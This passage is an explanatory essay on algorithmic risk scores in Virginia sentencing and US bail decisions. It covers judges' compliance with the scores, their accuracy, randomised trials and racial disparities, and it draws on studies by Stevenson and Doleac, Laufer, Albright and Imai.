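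The urn model describes a real court only if judges act on the ratings and their decisions affect people's later behaviour or records. It also assumes that a low-risk rating lowers the next score as much as a high-risk rating raises it, and that the order of the ratings doesn't matter. Laufer notes, however, that the PSA distinguishes recent missed court dates from older ones. The model also leaves out aging, which lowers most people's risk.

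The same ratings could occur without any feedback. Suppose each defendant has a fixed chance of a high-risk rating, all chances from 0% to 100% are equally common, and ratings have no effect on anyone. Each sequence of ratings would then have exactly the same probability as in the urn with one added ball. An auditor who saw only the ratings couldn't tell whether the court was making people riskier or identifying people who were already risky.

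Laufer calls his results "purely theoretical", but they support his criticism of the usual validation study, which scores people once and follows them for a year or two. Such a study can show that a score predicts rearrest, but not whether acting on an earlier score helped cause the rearrest.

### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

Virginia introduced its tool statewide for drug, theft and fraud convictions in July 2002. It was meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of eligible defendants so that judges could keep them out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002 for defendants who were and were not eligible for a score. If sentences changed only for eligible defendants, the tool was probably the reason.

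Judges responded to the scores. Defendants who just qualified for the low-risk recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But only 44% of defendants with the recommendation avoided jail or prison, while 16% of those without it did. One Virginia judge, explaining why he didn't rely on the scores, said, "I also don't go to psychics." Prosecutors share responsibility for departures from the recommendations, since most cases end in plea agreements.

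On average, the tool did not change the incarceration rate or the length of sentences for these offences. Longer sentences for people with high scores seem to have offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and the scores' influence declined over time.

One reason is that judges didn't want to imprison young people. The tool gave defendants under 23 high scores, but judges were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to incarcerate them than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Even so, the tool raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed the tool completely, the increase would have been about 15 points. Some of what looks like poor prediction by judges may therefore reflect their view that young people are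 less to blame.

The tool was also not very accurate. It had about a 58% chance of ranking a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used more information, including race, but its figure was only 59%. These defendants had all committed fairly minor offences, which makes them harder to tell apart than a more varied group.

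Risk scores for sex offences lowered average sentences, even though the tool could only raise the recommended maximum. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects judges from blame if someone they treat leniently commits another crime. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential campaign.

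Yi-Jen Ho studied over 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and theft convictions and reached a more favourable conclusion, that following the tool's recommendations reduces reoffending. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, low-risk recommendations made people more likely to avoid incarceration and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with 26% when the judge chose incarceration. But judges may have rejected the recommendation for people they correctly saw as more dangerous, which could explain the difference. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people just above and below the cutoff, and they found that incarceration reduced reoffending.

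In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much youth should reduce a sentence, which the tool was not designed to decide.

### Bail decisions in simulations and in courts

Much of the early optimism about algorithms came from a bail simulation that Jon Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues published in 2018. Nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied partly on the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those people's behaviour helps to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done.

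Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) summarise the results in *Man and Machine*, reporting that an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The study also found that judges put too much weight on the current charge, often releasing high-risk people charged with minor offences and jailing low-risk people charged with serious ones.

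Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one values the outcomes.

In the simulations, the algorithm decides. Actual courts have used algorithms to advise judges, who frequently ignore the advice, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. Kentucky has used a pretrial score since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In 2011, the state became one of the first to require judges to consider one, The Intercept (2020) reports. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants.

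Because the scores already existed, the economist Alex Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. She compared cases on either side of the cutoff, before and after June 2011. If judges use algorithms only to learn about risk, the recommendation should have changed nothing, since it gave them no new information about defendants. But a recommendation might also reduce the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can say that releasing the defendant was official advice.

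Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a crime if released. The judge rates the harm of unnecessary bail at 10 and the blame for a crime at 120. The expected blame from releasing the defendant is 12, so the judge sets bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 80, the expected blame falls to 8, and the judge releases the same defendant at the same risk. The recommendations did change bail decisions in Kentucky, which supports this second explanation. The explanation also fits the fall in sentences for sex offences in Virginia.

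Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of what a score adds. In Wisconsin, researchers randomly gave judges the PSA in some of 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when judges saw the PSA, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Judges' false positive and false negative rates did not differ between cases with and without the PSA, regardless of race or sex. The tool's own recommendations were harsher than judges' unaided decisions.

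In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests from four counties, where a judge decides on bail from paper files without a hearing. In the trial, the same judges saw the PSA for some defendants, chosen at random, and not for others. The table gives the share of cases in each group.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
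|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended no cash bail, judge agreed | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommended no cash bail, judge was harsher | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |

When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation rejected it about 72% of the time. Judges who didn't see it made a harsher decision than it recommended in about 80% of such cases. Showing judges the recommendation therefore had some effect, but much less than if they had always followed it.

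When judges saw a recommendation of release and followed it, 11.8% of defendants were later arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 14.8% when judges imposed harsher terms instead. The difference may be because judges noticed dangers the tool missed, or because bail made people worse off and more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would account for what a person is likely to do under each possible decision, information that Starr says risk scores lack. They describe a method for evaluating such scores but have not built one for courts.

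Both trials may also understate the effect of risk scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that most studies treat a judge's readiness to follow a tool as fixed. But a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may start to weigh age and criminal history the same way in the other half. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then look more alike, even though the tool had changed how the judge decides both.

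### Whether scores widen racial gaps

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's tool increased racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the low-risk recommendation, Black defendants' probability of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and the relative length of their sentences rose by about 17%. The incarceration estimate is less certain than the sentence-length estimate.

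Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher average scores. The rest came from judges, who were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. In the later appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about 15% longer than those of white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The difference was still about 12% when Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants before the same judge. Ho found a similar pattern among people with low scores. Judges more often refused Black defendants the recommended alternative to jail, and Black defendants served about a month longer on average than similar white defendants.

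Judges can therefore sentence groups unequally even when the scores they use meet every statistical criterion. Suppose a perfectly accurate tool scores 200 Black and 200 white defendants, and half of each group will reoffend. The tool recommends prison for those who will reoffend and probation for those who won't, but judges depart from its recommendations as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
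|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 100 | 100 |
| Imprisoned despite a low score | 50 | 40 |
| High scores | 100 | 100 |
| Imprisoned with a high score | 90 | 80 |
| Total imprisoned | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Like the predictor in Laufer's thesis, this tool makes no errors, and here it also flags both groups equally often. Auditors who checked only the scores would find nothing wrong. They would have to check the sentences to see that a Black defendant who wasn't going to reoffend had a 50% chance of prison, compared with 40% for a white one.

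Judges can cause such a gap without considering race. They might make exceptions for people with private lawyers or supportive families, which white defendants might have more often. Such exceptions could be reasonable in each case and still favour one group overall. Forcing judges to follow the tool would remove these unequal exceptions, but it wouldn't necessarily help Black defendants when the scores differ by race. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance with the tool in Virginia raised Black defendants' relative probability of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points. The increase disappeared when low-risk people diverted from prison served short jail terms instead of avoiding custody altogether.

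The table also doesn't show whether the tool widened the racial gap. To find that out, researchers would need to know what the same judges would have done without it. If they would have imprisoned 150 of the Black defendants and 120 of the white ones, the gap would have been 15 percentage points, and the tool would have reduced it to 10, even though judges overrode it unequally.

### Judges as predictors

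Bail decisions made without a risk score still show racial disparities. In 2019, Laufer collected 4,889 bail decisions from Philadelphia, which did not use the PSA. Courts released 51% of Black defendants without requiring cash up front, compared with 73% of other defendants. Black defendants were also more likely to spend time in detention (32% versus 22%). These figures don't adjust for charges or criminal history, so they don't show that judges treated similar people differently.

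Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail in Miami and Philadelphia comes closer to showing this. It compares reoffending among marginal defendants, those whom judges were only just willing to release. If marginal white defendants reoffend more often than marginal Black defendants, judges are accepting less risk from Black defendants than from white ones. According to Laufer, the study found significant racial bias by this measure. Comparing only marginal defendants avoids the problem of infra-marginality.

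Some judges predict better than algorithms, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, a few of whom improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. A court that kept only the good overrides might do better than either the algorithm or its judges alone, but it would have to know which judges to trust. So far, the evidence on that comes from a small group of bail judges.
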